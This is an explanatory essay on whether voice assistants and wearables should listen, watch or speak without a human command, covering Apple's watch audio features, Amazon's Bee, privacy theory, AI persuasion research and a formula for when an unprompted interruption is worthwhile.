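# Should Machines Speak, Listen or Watch Without a Human Command?

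## How machines listen, watch and speak, with and without a command

A voice assistant, such as Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, is a program that answers spoken requests aloud or carries them out, for example by playing a song or switching on a lamp. These programs run on phones, watches, home speakers and, more recently, glasses and bracelets. All these devices have microphones, and some have cameras. For years, the convention was that a person said a name, tapped a screen or held down a button before the machine responded. An article in The New Indian Express on Apple's latest watches describes a move away from that convention towards "ambient AI", meaning devices that process the sounds around them and pick out what their wearer might find useful.

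The move raises a design and policy question about whether AI systems should speak, listen or watch only when a person tells them to, or may also do so on their own initiative. The answer may differ for speaking, listening and watching. A speaker that interrupts dinner with a traffic report annoys everyone at the table, but it may not have picked up anything they said. A watch can take notes on the same dinner without disturbing anyone, and give its owner a summary that night of what the guests said about their jobs and health.

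Unprompted speech is spoken output that no person asked for at that moment. Unprompted sensing is capturing or interpreting sound, images or other signals that no person asked the device to capture at that moment. A proactive assistant, which offers information or help before anyone asks, usually needs both.

### Waiting for a wake word

A wake word is the word or phrase, such as "Hey Siri", that makes a voice assistant start processing a request. Detecting it is difficult because it can come at any time and the device must use little power while waiting. Apple describes Siri's solution as a series of checks that starts with a low-power test, followed by more precise ones.

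The microphone streams sound without pause to a small low-power detector, which takes it in short frames. For each frame a neural network estimates how likely it is that the speaker has reached this or that point in the wake phrase. A hidden Markov model, a standard statistical tool for sequences, then joins up the estimates from one frame to the next. In its textbook form the calculation looks like this:

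F(i, t) = q(i, t) + max [ F(i, t−1) + s(i), F(i−1, t−1) + m(i−1) ]

Here F(i, t) is the score for having reached the i-th sound of the phrase at frame t, and q(i, t) is the network's log-probability that frame t belongs to that sound. The terms s(i) and m(i−1) are log-weights for staying on a sound and for moving on from the one before. Taking the larger of the two options lets the phrase score well whether the speaker says it slowly or quickly. When the score for the last sound passes a threshold, the detector registers a match.

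The threshold is a compromise. If it is too low, the device can start recording or responding to phrases that only resemble the wake word, which is called a false activation. If it is too high, the device can fail to react when its owner says the wake word.

When Siri detects a possible match for its wake phrase, a checker goes over the same audio with higher precision, while a speaker-identification system estimates whether the enrolled user said the phrase. Another system then analyzes the full utterance to filter out speech that wasn't directed at Siri. To make rechecking possible, wake-word devices keep the latest moments of sound in a rolling buffer, a small stretch of memory in which new sound keeps overwriting old.

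Once the checks agree, the device treats the speech as a request, turns it into text, works out an answer and speaks it. Where this happens depends on the request. Apple says that it processes the audio of Siri requests on the device whenever possible, and that Siri can also use Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers that the company says store nothing. By default Apple keeps no audio recordings, but it does use computer-generated transcripts to improve Siri. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* adds that Apple stores those transcripts and may review a subset of them, and that Siri may send audio to Apple to process a request.

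A device that waits for a spoken command is already listening, just as a camera that responds to a hand wave must already be watching. In its guidance on Apple's AI features, the US Army's special operations command (USASOC) acknowledges that Siri has privacy safeguards but still recommends turning it off so that the device never listens.

Taken literally, "no sensing without a command" would outlaw the wake word, because a device has to be listening already to hear one. The rule can be followed strictly only if the device doesn't need the same microphone to detect the command, as with a button that a person presses to talk or a hardware switch that disconnects the microphone. A talk button usually works through software, which the owner has to trust not to use the microphone between presses. With a switch that breaks the circuit, the owner doesn't need to trust the software. People who call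 a wake-word speaker "command only" must mean something looser, that the device looks for one phrase and discards everything else within moments. That is a sensible rule, but the device still captures sound without a command, and the rule only governs what it does with that sound afterward.

### What a rule could restrict

"Sensing" covers several steps that a designer or legislator can restrict separately. Capture is a microphone or camera turning sound or images into a signal. Interpretation is software extracting information from that signal. Siri's detector extracts only whether someone said its trigger phrase, while a transcriber extracts every word. Storage means keeping the signal, or what the software extracted from it, for seconds or for years. Transmission sends either of them off the device, perhaps to the owner's phone or a company's servers. Speech is the device's spoken output.

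A device can perform some of these steps without the others. A gadget that listens all day for the doorbell captures every sound, interprets almost nothing and keeps no sound. An old-fashioned dictation machine captures sound only while somebody holds the button down, but keeps every word until somebody erases the tape. A ban on capture without a command would apply only to the doorbell gadget, and a ban on storing other people's words only to the dictation machine. For a bystander, meaning a person within range of a device who neither owns it nor chose its settings, the dictation machine is probably the bigger worry, even though it records only on command.

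On-device processing means interpreting sensor data on the device instead of sending it to a company's servers. It restricts only transmission, so a device could transcribe every conversation in a house and keep the transcripts for a decade, and its maker could still truthfully advertise on-device processing. If a device sends a short text summary instead of raw audio, the server can't recover voices, tone or background noise.

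### Commands and permissions

People can authorize a machine in two ways. A per-use command is an instruction that someone gives each time, such as pressing a button or asking aloud for the weather. A standing permission is a setting that someone switches on once and that lets the device sense or speak later without further instruction. For example, someone might tick a box that lets a watch take notes on every conversation at the office. That permission is still in force weeks later, even if the owner has forgotten about it.

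Companies tend to describe the user as being in control whether the user gives a command or turns on a setting, and the user does decide in both cases. But people nearby can tell from a spoken request or a raised wrist that a device is about to do something, while a setting in a menu gives them no sign. El Destape's *Cómo funciona Live Rewind, la función en prueba del Apple Watch* reports that privacy advocates object for this reason, because the user's decision to turn on a feature is not the consent of everyone around the user.

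Crossing the two kinds of act with the presence or absence of a prompt gives four combinations.

| | Output when someone asks | Output when nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensing when someone asks** | A phone assistant that works only while the owner holds a button | Spoken directions on a trip the driver started; a spoken reminder that the owner dictated earlier |
| **Sensing when nobody asks** | A wake-word speaker; a watch that summarizes the day's conversations for the owner to read later | A watch alert on hearing a siren; a speaker that joins in on what it has overheard |

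The wake-word speaker belongs in the lower row. It belongs in the upper row only under the looser reading, in which detecting a single phrase and discarding the rest does not count as sensing.

The reminder is also hard to classify. Nobody asks for it when it sounds, so it counts as unprompted speech, but the owner initiated it and the machine only kept the time. In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) object to labeling simple reminders and recommendations as proactive, since these work quite differently from systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. They borrow a stricter definition from organizational psychology, where proactive behavior is self-initiated and aims to change a future situation. A navigation system that suggests another route before a traffic jam forms comes closer to meeting that definition. The grid records whether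 anyone asked, so a machine with little or no initiative can still fall in the right-hand column.

### Apple's Audio Intelligence

An instructive example on sale in 2026 is Apple's Audio Intelligence, a set of four features that use one microphone system in four different ways. It runs on the Apple Watch Series 12 and the Apple Watch Ultra 4, both unveiled in September. Sound Recognition and Music Recognition came first. Siri Recap and Live Rewind followed on November 3 in the first developer beta of watchOS 27.3, the watch operating system, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). Later that month, El Destape described Live Rewind as in public beta. TecnoAndroid's *watchOS 27.3 porta due nuovi stili al quadrante Siri Modular* gives December as the expected date of the official release.

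All four depend on what Apple calls the Secure Exclave, a part of the watch's S11 chip that handles sensor data separately from the rest of the system. Apple says that sound goes into a protected buffer there, that the operating system, apps, the wearer and Apple itself cannot access it, and that the exclave deletes the data after processing it.

**Sound Recognition** needs the least interpretation. The watch listens continuously for sounds such as sirens, alarms and doorbells, and notifies the wearer when it detects one, even if the phone is elsewhere. Apple notes that this is useful to deaf and hard-of-hearing people. All the processing happens on the watch and phone. Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026) reports that the watch never records the sounds it is listening for.

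The watch listens and sends alerts without a command, the combination that sounds most alarming in the abstract, but it recognizes only a short list of noises and alerts only its wearer. Apple calls each of the four features opt-in, though a person who had already turned on Sound Recognition on an iPhone gets it on the watch automatically. Permission for the phone's microphone thus extends to one that goes wherever the wearer goes.

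**Music Recognition** detects a song playing in the background and shows its title and artist in the Smart Stack, the watch's scrolling set of information panels. If the watch has detected music when the wearer opens the Smart Stack, the Secure Exclave makes an acoustic signature of the song, which nobody can turn back into the original audio. The watch sends the signature, but not the audio, to the servers of Shazam, Apple's song-identification service. The watch therefore detects music without a command but sends nothing to Shazam until the wearer opens the Smart Stack. That is an ambiguous command, because the wearer may only want to check the weather.

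**Live Rewind** shows the wearer the last 15 seconds of speech as text after a double press on the Digital Crown, the dial on the side of the watch. The watch and phone do the speech recognition themselves. The text disappears for good about 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it, in which case the device sends it to Private Cloud Compute.

Apple says that Live Rewind activates only on a deliberate double press. This is true of the text, but the watch must already have captured the sound, which arrived before the press. Apple's privacy paper, quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work*, describes a buffer in which new audio continuously replaces old. A button is normally the surest sign that a device senses only on request, but this one retrieves speech from audio the watch was already constantly capturing.

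The notice to other people also comes after the fact. When activated, the watch plays a chime, even in silent mode or with headphones connected, and shows an animation and a microphone symbol across the display. Someone sitting nearby learns from the chime that the watch has just transcribed their last few sentences. They had no chance to lower their voice beforehand, but the chime at least lets them object.

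**Siri Recap** does the most interpretation and sends sound the farthest. It keeps notes on the wearer's conversations through the day, under a standing permission that can follow a schedule such as "only at work" or "never at night". A lightweight model on the S11 chip only detects whether people nearby are speaking. When it detects a conversation, sound starts entering the protected buffer. The watch encrypts the sound and sends it to the Secure Exclave of the paired iPhone, which must be a recent model. The phone decrypts the sound there, transcribes it and condenses it.

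The phone condenses the transcript before the text leaves the wearer's possession. Apple says that the condensed text is designed to be less than half the transcript's length, and that the phone removes filler, repetition and content suggestive of tone while preserving the topics. The phone then sends this text, with some contextual information, to Private Cloud Compute, where Apple's models write a short summary and send it back, encrypted, to the phone and watch. The wearer gets a title and key points but never sees a transcript. Summaries can delete themselves after up to seven days unless the wearer saves them.

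Apple leaves out speaker labels, but a name mentioned in the conversation may still appear in the summary. It designed the feature to favor the conversation the wearer can hear best, and to pause while the wearer listens to something through paired headphones. Filters are meant to remove financial data and identity numbers, but Apple warns that they may miss some. People under 18 cannot use the feature, which will launch in English and will not be available in the EU at first.

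Siri Recap makes no sound to alert the people around it. The watch tells its wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops. Nicole Nguyen, a Wall Street Journal columnist whose week with the watch appeared in Mint, found that an icon lights up in the Control Center, the wearer's panel of quick settings, but that there is no chime. Live Rewind does announce itself, though it reads back only 15 seconds and Siri Recap can run all day. A chime at the start of every conversation might be unbearable, and Live Rewind can show a person's exact words while Siri Recap gives only the gist, which may explain the difference. Still, bystanders have no way to tell when Siri Recap is running. Apple asks wearers to be considerate where conversations might be private.

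Nearly all of this rests on Apple's word. The company says independent experts can check the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, but press descriptions of the watch mostly repeat its eleven-page privacy paper. Fortuna (2026), in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, is more useful because his work involves extracting data from Apple devices. He respects the engineering but doubts that any chip design can fix the rest of the problem. If Apple's description is accurate, it answers worries about storage and transmission rather well. The watch would still listen without a command, though, and a court may not agree with engineers that "no recording exists".

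### Bee, Alexa+, Meta's glasses and OpenAI's speaker

Amazon's Bee does much the same job as Siri Recap and keeps more. Bee Frontier, a $74.99 bracelet that can also be clipped to clothing, turns conversations into summaries, reminders and to-do lists. It is already on sale. Bee Eclipse, a card-sized version that attaches to the back of a phone, had not yet been released when Cybernews' *Amazon’s new wearables listen to conversations, sparking privacy concerns* covered the launch in October.

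One press turns either device on or off, and a light shows when it is on. In form, each use requires a command. But Frontier's battery lasts up to seven days, so one press can cover a lot of talk unless the owner sets the device to switch off after five or fifteen minutes of silence.

Nguyen, who wore both devices, reports that Bee streams audio over Bluetooth to the phone and from there to Amazon's Bee Private Compute servers, which transcribe and summarize it. With Apple's Siri Recap, only condensed text goes to the servers. Amazon says that it deletes the audio after processing and that nobody, including Amazon, can access customers' data. A word-for-word transcript remains, encrypted with keys that only the customer's device controls, and the customer can delete it.

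Bee also produces more output without being asked. It recommends personal goals and drafts follow-up emails. If customers connect it to Amazon.com, an item they mention aloud can appear as a recommendation on the Amazon homepage. All of this reaches the owner in writing, so it never interrupts a conversation.

A customer who links Bee to Alexa+, the current generation of Amazon's voice assistant, can ask for a meeting summary or the name of the book a friend suggested. The Echo speaker uses voice ID to recognize the customer before giving out Bee's notes. This pairing shares a place in the grid with the ordinary wake-word speaker because both speak on request and sense without one, but they differ in how much they have gathered by the time someone asks.

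Meta's smart glasses add a camera at eye level. Nguyen considers the watch and the Bee bracelet more covert than the glasses, and the people she met were surprised to hear that a device on her wrist was recording them. Cybernews mentions recent claims that the glasses sometimes record conversations without prompting, but it offers no test or document to support them.

The public knows of OpenAI's speaker only through press reports. Jony Ive, formerly Apple's design chief, is developing it with OpenAI, which bought his hardware startup in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, cites Bloomberg's description of a device with a camera, a battery and parts that move on their own. TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) takes the shape and price in its title from a later Bloomberg report. Mirchandani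 (2026), in *OpenAI’s first hardware product sounds more like a companion than a speaker*, says the device will combine ChatGPT with advanced sensors and a proactive assistant. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*, says it will learn its users' habits and should go on sale in 2027.

If those reports hold up, this would be the clearest case yet of a household product built for the lower right of the grid, with cameras, microphones and a voice that all work without a prompt. Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive who helped create the iPhone, sees a commercial reason for it. He argues in Sen's *Why Sam Altman Needs Jony Ive to Build a Physical AI Device* that better answers depend on context from the physical world, and that OpenAI has to build its own hardware because Apple's privacy limits keep that context inside the phone. Sen cautions that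 the specifications could still change. Apple sued OpenAI in July, alleging that it misused trade secrets to speed up the device, and OpenAI rejected the allegation in a September court filing.

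## Arguments for and against requiring a human command

Few of the arguments for requiring a command justify restricting all four of capture, storage, transmission and speech, and the arguments against it also apply to only some of these steps.

### Control over one's own rooms

People decide who may enter their home, when, and on what terms. A device that listens or talks takes part in what happens in a room much as a visitor does, so the residents should have the same say over it. Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants*, use the term territorial privacy for a person's right to determine when and how others may take part in their own space. They argue that a wake word lets people actively control when the device is on. People are likely to feel less in control of a device that listens continuously,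 and its audio could be used to track them at home and draw conclusions about their families, preferences and habits.

The argument that residents should control what happens in their home applies to machines that speak as well as those that listen or watch, because an uninvited voice also intrudes on a room. But it only requires that the residents decide, and one decision can cover many occasions, just as someone can give a neighbor a key without losing control of the front door. A standing permission could therefore satisfy the argument for the person who gave it. It does less for a spouse, lodger or teenager who shares the room, because one person's account often controls the settings.

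Defining privacy as control over information about oneself works less well for explaining what people may expect once that information has left the room. Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, sees a deep problem with this definition and has spent two decades developing an alternative.

### Information that stays in its setting

The alternative is contextual integrity, a theory Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) to explain why surveillance in public places can be wrong. The theory holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A description of a flow must include the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is passed on.

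Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she drinks too much. She is the sender and the subject, the doctor is the recipient, the information concerns her health, and the condition is that it stays confidential, though a specialist may need to know. If the doctor sold the information to a marketing company, the recipient and the condition would change, and the patient would rightly feel betrayed.

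The blog post *apple is listening who consented* (2026) describes a hypothetical British clinician who wears an Apple Watch to appointments because Siri Recap is useful. When a patient talks about her drinking, her words now also go to the clinician's phone and Apple's servers, and she is not told. It hardly matters that the summary is short, because the privacy norm is about who learns of her drinking. Apple does not name health among the categories for its filters.

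In this example, contextual integrity counts mainly against storage and transmission and does not forbid listening as such. Nissenbaum (2019) writes in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that what matters under her theory is "only whether the flow is appropriate, not whether it takes place at all". Capture can still break a norm. Defenders of street cameras tend to say that any passerby could see the same thing, and Nissenbaum answers that the camera removes reciprocity, because the people in view can no longer see who is looking at them. A microphone on a wrist does something similar at a dinner table, where the guests could previously look around and know who was listening.

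Nissenbaum's theory has trouble with the lowest level of sensing. She acknowledges that some raw signals, such as mouse clicks, motion detection and bare GPS coordinates, seem to mean nothing by themselves and so fall entirely outside its norms. A chip that registers only whether somebody nearby is talking produces similar signals, yet a year of its readings could show when a couple stopped speaking to each other.

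New devices also arrive before people have settled the norms for using them. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of camera glasses, rates shared expectations about recording as clear for phones and ordinary cameras but ambiguous for the glasses. In such cases the theory calls for comparing the new setting with a similar, older one. A departure from the older norms is suspect, but it may still be acceptable if it serves general moral values or the purposes of the setting.

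Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks courts would do harm by using contextual integrity as a legal test. A note-taking watch could be compared to a diary, a secretary or a hidden microphone, and each comparison gives a different result. Companies that go to court often and hire good lawyers will be better at arguing for the comparison that suits them. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis predicts that even neutral judges would generally side with companies and that privacy protection would shrink over time. He offers no replacement and allows that every other theory may be worse. His objection is serious for contextual integrity as a legal test, but much weaker in the clinic, where the norm is old and everybody knows it.

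### People who never agreed

The clinic also illustrates the bystander argument, which holds that recording or analyzing what someone says in private requires that person's agreement, and that the owner of a device can't give it for them.

Developers of these systems sometimes acknowledge that they affect people who have not agreed to their use. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) describes an assistant that follows a conversation and offers hints to one wearer. It says that the other people present did not consent to monitoring and cannot see the profile the assistant keeps. When the assistant offers a hint by mistake, it interrupts everyone. The paper considers consent from non-users, disclosure norms and a limit on how long to keep the profile necessary for deployment, but addresses none of them. The test data raises a similar problem, because the speakers agreed to have their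 meetings recorded for research on meetings, and the team then used their words to trigger someone else's assistant.

Whittaker (2026) points out in *Watch what you say* that Apple has not explained how other people can opt out of its customers' watches. He quotes Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, who objects that technology companies present privacy as a personal responsibility when it depends as much on social contracts.

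One reply is that people have always been free to remember. A guest may go home and write down everything the host said, and nobody thinks that requires permission. Em, a privacy writer whom Whittaker also interviewed, grants that anyone can make notes on their conversations, but she says the technology makes it normal at all times and in every context. The EFF's *Who's Really Watching What Smartglasses See?* makes a similar point about cameras, arguing that people in public expect others to see them, but that this doesn't make it acceptable to catalog and identify everyone. The difference in scale matters because a watch can record every dinner without anyone noticing, while a guest who wrote up every dinner would soon stop being invited.

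A better reply is to build assistants that record less. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (2026) describes CONCORD, a design for an assistant that captures only its owner's speech by checking in real time who is speaking. Assistants belonging to different people can then exchange information, under rules that depend on how their owners know each other. This would protect bystanders considerably, but not completely. As with a wake word, the microphone still picks up everyone, so the design limits only what happens to the sound afterward. The owner's half of a conversation can also reveal the other half. For example, "I'm so sorry, when is the operation?" shows that the other person mentioned an upcoming operation.

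Klosowski adds that people should be free to talk without fear that technology is documenting everything they say. This argument depends on people holding back when a device may be listening. Tabassum and colleagues mention an earlier study in which researchers recorded ten people's surroundings all day. The participants worried about exposing confidential material and giving a false picture of themselves, but the study was small, and their worry doesn't show that they spoke less freely.

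If monitoring makes people more careful about what they say, the effect depends on whether they believe they are being monitored. Hidden monitoring that nobody suspects would not have this effect, while a chime announcing it at the start of every meal might make the whole table careful. Notifying people helps with consent but could therefore make them less willing to speak. A storage limit that people trust would help with both problems.

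### Attention

People can object to interruptions even if they don't mind being listened to. They can argue that a person's attention is limited and their own, so others shouldn't take it unasked. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996), Weiser and Brown of Xerox PARC expected computers to spread into walls, chairs and clothing. They distinguished the center of attention from the periphery, which is whatever a person is attuned to without attending to it explicitly. A driver normally ignores the sound of the engine but notices a strange noise immediately. Calm technology moves easily between periphery and center, and "the individual, not the environment, must be in charge" of the movement.

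One of their examples is an office with a window onto the hallway. Someone on the phone there can see that the same colleague has looked in three times and decide what to do. In an open-plan office, the colleague stands beside the desk, and the person on the phone has to respond to be polite.

Unprompted speech from a machine is much like an interruption from a colleague standing beside the desk. People can glance at a phone notification or ignore it, but everyone in the room hears a spoken one as soon as the machine plays it.

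Weiser and Brown thought technology should put more information in the periphery of people's attention, though. They admired the Dangling String, an eight-foot piece of plastic that hung from a small motor in an office ceiling and twitched with the traffic on the computer network. It ran all day without a command, and people in nearby offices could see and hear how busy the network was. Their argument counts against sentences spoken aloud at a bad moment, but it allows a light, a faint sound or a message that waits. It gives no reason to restrict sensing.

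Giving a command takes attention too. Tabassum and colleagues cite a study of twelve people which found that a query to a voice assistant creates a lapse in a group's conversation even when only one person is using the device. A machine that had been following the conversation might sometimes disturb people less than one that needed a command. Whether an interruption is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to help, which has to be calculated.

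### Sellers and persuaders

Companies that sell products or advertising have their own reasons to make devices listen and speak. Amazon and Google have patented ways for voice assistants to pick keywords out of ambient speech and use them to target advertisements, according to Tabassum and colleagues. The patents don't show that either company does this. Apple paid $95 million to settle a lawsuit over similar claims. Plaintiffs said they saw advertisements for Air Jordan sneakers or the restaurant chain Olive Garden after talking about them, according to Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* Apple had denied selling such conversations to marketers, and the settlement doesn't establish that the claims were true.

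Even enthusiasts for assistants that speak first expect commercial pressure to make them speak more. Miksik, Munasinghe and colleagues (2020), who built such an assistant, write in *Building Proactive Voice Assistants* that the number of announcements could grow as advertisers and app developers find ways of attracting "ears". Owners may switch off a machine that pesters them, which gives the company a reason to hold back, but only from pestering that people recognize. They may not mind a friendly suggestion of a restaurant that has paid for the mention.

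Requiring a command would reduce the number of sales pitches, but it would not make the remaining ones more honest. If someone asks a smart speaker to order batteries, the company that runs it still chooses which brand to offer first. Banning paid content in unprompted speech and the use of overheard talk for advertising would address the seller's motive more directly.

The worry grows if machines are good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were chatting with,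 and compared the results with those of a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral.

The human debaters received generous help. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics and were paid for their research, and top performers could win up to £1,000. They later had eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

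| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with a neutral chat. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

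The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were barely more likely to feel that a partner had lied when more of its claims were false.

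Reading one of those 294-word replies aloud would take about two minutes, and few people would listen for that long. An AI talking through a speaker would therefore lose much of its advantage over people. But the slowed-down AI still matched coached debaters, who had moved opinions by nearly ten points. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech, where rapport may matter more.

The researchers did not test unprompted conversation either. Every participant had signed up and was being paid, so a command rule would not have prevented any of the persuasion they measured. The case for a rule rests on repeated conversations. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and about four and a half months after the charity chats they could detect no effect on a new donation. They conclude that the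 consequences may depend on how often people talk to an AI, and whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect is untested. A device that can start a conversation every morning removes one limit on how often people talk to an AI. That is a reason to keep unprompted speech away from politics, fundraising and sales, though it hardly applies to a timer.

Anyone within earshot, or a voice on the television, may be able to misdirect a device that acts on whatever it hears. This security concern applies more to acting than to listening or speaking.

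### What a command requirement costs

People can ask only for what they know to ask for. In *Profoundly Proactive*, the investor and blogger Siegler (2026) describes a "blank page" problem with the new AI assistants, which can do so much that their owners may ask for nothing. He praises assistants that watch his email and remind him to answer before a deadline, but admits that too many reminders would annoy people and that suggestions drawn from personal data can seem creepy.

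Someone may not know what an assistant can do, which a menu or a few examples would fix. Or she may not know that something has happened, such as a train being canceled or a meeting being moved, so she has no reason to ask. The second kind of ignorance is a good argument for unprompted output, but it doesn't show that the output has to be spoken, since Siegler's reminders don't need a voice.

In Stacey on IoT's *Should our digital assistants speak before being spoken to?*, Kevin Tofel argues that they should. When he forgets an appointment, his wife tells him it's time to leave rather than flashing the lights. He would like his speaker to do the same, with a "do not disturb" setting for people who don't want this. He points out that talking is technically easier than understanding speech, and that a device can make announcements without a microphone. He also wants the speaker to say "Barb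 is home" when his security system detects her arrival. This requires no listening, but it does require tracking Barb.

Miksik and colleagues make the broadest claim, that assistants that only respond to commands are needlessly limited. They worked at Emotech Labs, a British company, on a robot with cameras, microphones and software meant to interpret what is happening in a room. Their premise is that a good assistant gives "the right information in the right way at the right time", and a device without information about its surroundings can't determine when the time is right.

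They acknowledge that the device could distract people or read a private message aloud in front of a visitor, so they want it to speak only when it can infer with confidence that the user is willing to listen. To do that, it has to detect who is in the room and what each person is doing. They say it should do this in the background, because repeatedly asking whether the user is there would quickly annoy her.

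A device needs to sense more of its surroundings to avoid interrupting people when it speaks. A speaker with no sensors will talk over a phone call, so one that never does must be monitoring calls. Anyone who wants both fewer interruptions and less surveillance has to give up some spoken announcements. Written messages avoid most of this problem because the owner chooses when to read them.

A rule requiring a human command is harder to defend for warnings. Someone who sees smoke coming from a neighbor's kitchen and says nothing has done wrong, even though the neighbor never asked. Machines have no duties, but their makers might have a duty to warn if a product already detects the danger and can easily report it. That duty would cover capture, interpretation and speech, but seldom storage. If a company may decide what counts as a warning, it can expand the duty without limit. Tofel's idea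 of a speaker that suggests he stop working at 11 p.m., for example, is a kindness that nobody has a duty to provide. The exception to the command rule needs to cover only serious and immediate harm, and even then false alarms burden everyone present.

Requiring a command also excludes people who can't give one. Some people can't say a wake word clearly or press a button, and a deaf person can't ask about a siren she hasn't heard. Apple's Sound Recognition would be pointless if its user had to ask each time. These are strong reasons for exceptions, but the exceptions can be narrow, since a siren detector doesn't need to keep anybody's conversation. Disabled and older people can lose privacy too, particularly if a relative installs the device. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), a case study of voice devices with older adults, applies Nissenbaum's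 theory of privacy to the home and warns of devices that send information out of it without the users' knowledge.

### Does standing permission settle the matter?

Defenders of always-on devices can answer many of these objections by arguing that adults may decide in advance. A person who sets up a monthly bank payment doesn't lose her autonomy because nobody asks her to approve it each month. Similarly, if she wants her watch to take notes at work, requiring her to press a button before every meeting doesn't protect her from anything she objects to.

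The best objection is that people rarely understand what they agree to. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) describes a transparency paradox in website privacy notices. A notice that covers every use of the data is too long to read, and a short one leaves out the details that matter. Apple's watch fits this pattern, with a readable support page and a long privacy paper. Patients also sign consent forms for surgery that they don't fully understand, but they can rely on medical training, licensing, professional codes and oversight by other doctors. Nissenbaum argues that people online have only the agreement to rely on.

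A person can understand "take notes on my conversations from nine to five" better than she can understand an advertising network. If a device's owner gives standing permission that specific, the device reminds her that it is on, and she can easily turn it off, the autonomy argument gives little reason to stop her. Standing permission may well be enough for the owner, but where her data goes afterward needs outside checks, because she cannot learn that from the device's settings.

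An owner's choice of the hours when a watch may listen does nothing for bystanders, such as a colleague across the table, who had no part in it. A notice would help if the colleague could act on it, by leaving or by asking the owner to turn the watch off. That may work among friends. A patient who hears a chime in a consulting room can object too, but she may have waited weeks for the appointment, and she would have to object to her doctor.

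## A calculation of when unasked speech is worth the interruption

An interruption is worthwhile if it is likely enough to help, given the harm it does when it doesn't. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, showed how to calculate the minimum probability of helping that justifies an interruption. He was working on LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want the calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. In one mode, an animated character asked the question in a synthetic voice, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away" aloud.

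### The interruption threshold

Suppose a kitchen speaker could say something to its owner now. Either she wants to hear it or she doesn't, and either the speaker talks or it stays silent. Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes a value to the user, written u. If p is the probability that she wants the remark, given everything the machine has sensed, the expected values are:

Speaking: p × u(speak, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(speak, unwanted)

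Silence: p × u(silent, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(silent, unwanted)

Horvitz plots both as straight lines against p. They cross at a probability he calls p*, and the system should act only when p is above it. To find p*, let B be the benefit of a wanted remark, u(speak, wanted) − u(silent, wanted), and let C be the cost of an unwanted one, u(silent, unwanted) − u(speak, unwanted). Subtracting the second line from the first gives the expected gain from speaking, pB − (1 − p)C, which is zero when

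p* = C / (C + B)

Speaking unasked is worthwhile when the probability that the remark is wanted exceeds the interruption threshold, p* = C/(B + C), where B is the benefit of a wanted remark and C is the harm of an unwanted one. If B is 10 points and C is 2, p* is 2/12, or about 0.17, so the machine can be wrong five times for each time it is right and still break even. If B is 10,000 because the kitchen is on fire, p* falls to about one in 5,000. The formula does not account for people learning to ignore alarms that are usually false.

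B is easy to overstate, because a remark is worth only what the owner gains by hearing it now instead of finding out for herself later. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, made this point about email. In simplified form, their value of an alert is

B = loss per minute of delay × minutes until she would have looked anyway

Suppose news of a canceled train loses one point of value a minute. If the user would otherwise have checked her phone in ten minutes, the benefit of telling her immediately, B, is 10. If she is holding the phone and would have seen the message within a minute, B is 1. Grouping messages can also help, because one announcement covering six messages provides the value of all six with a single interruption, though a longer announcement is more disruptive. This favors a spoken summary in the evening over six remarks during the day, as long as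 none of the messages is urgent.

Designers still use this structure. *PASK* (2026), which describes an assistant that follows a stream of text and decides when to help, defines the assistant's goal as the reward for helping minus a weighted penalty for interrupting.

### A day with a talking assistant

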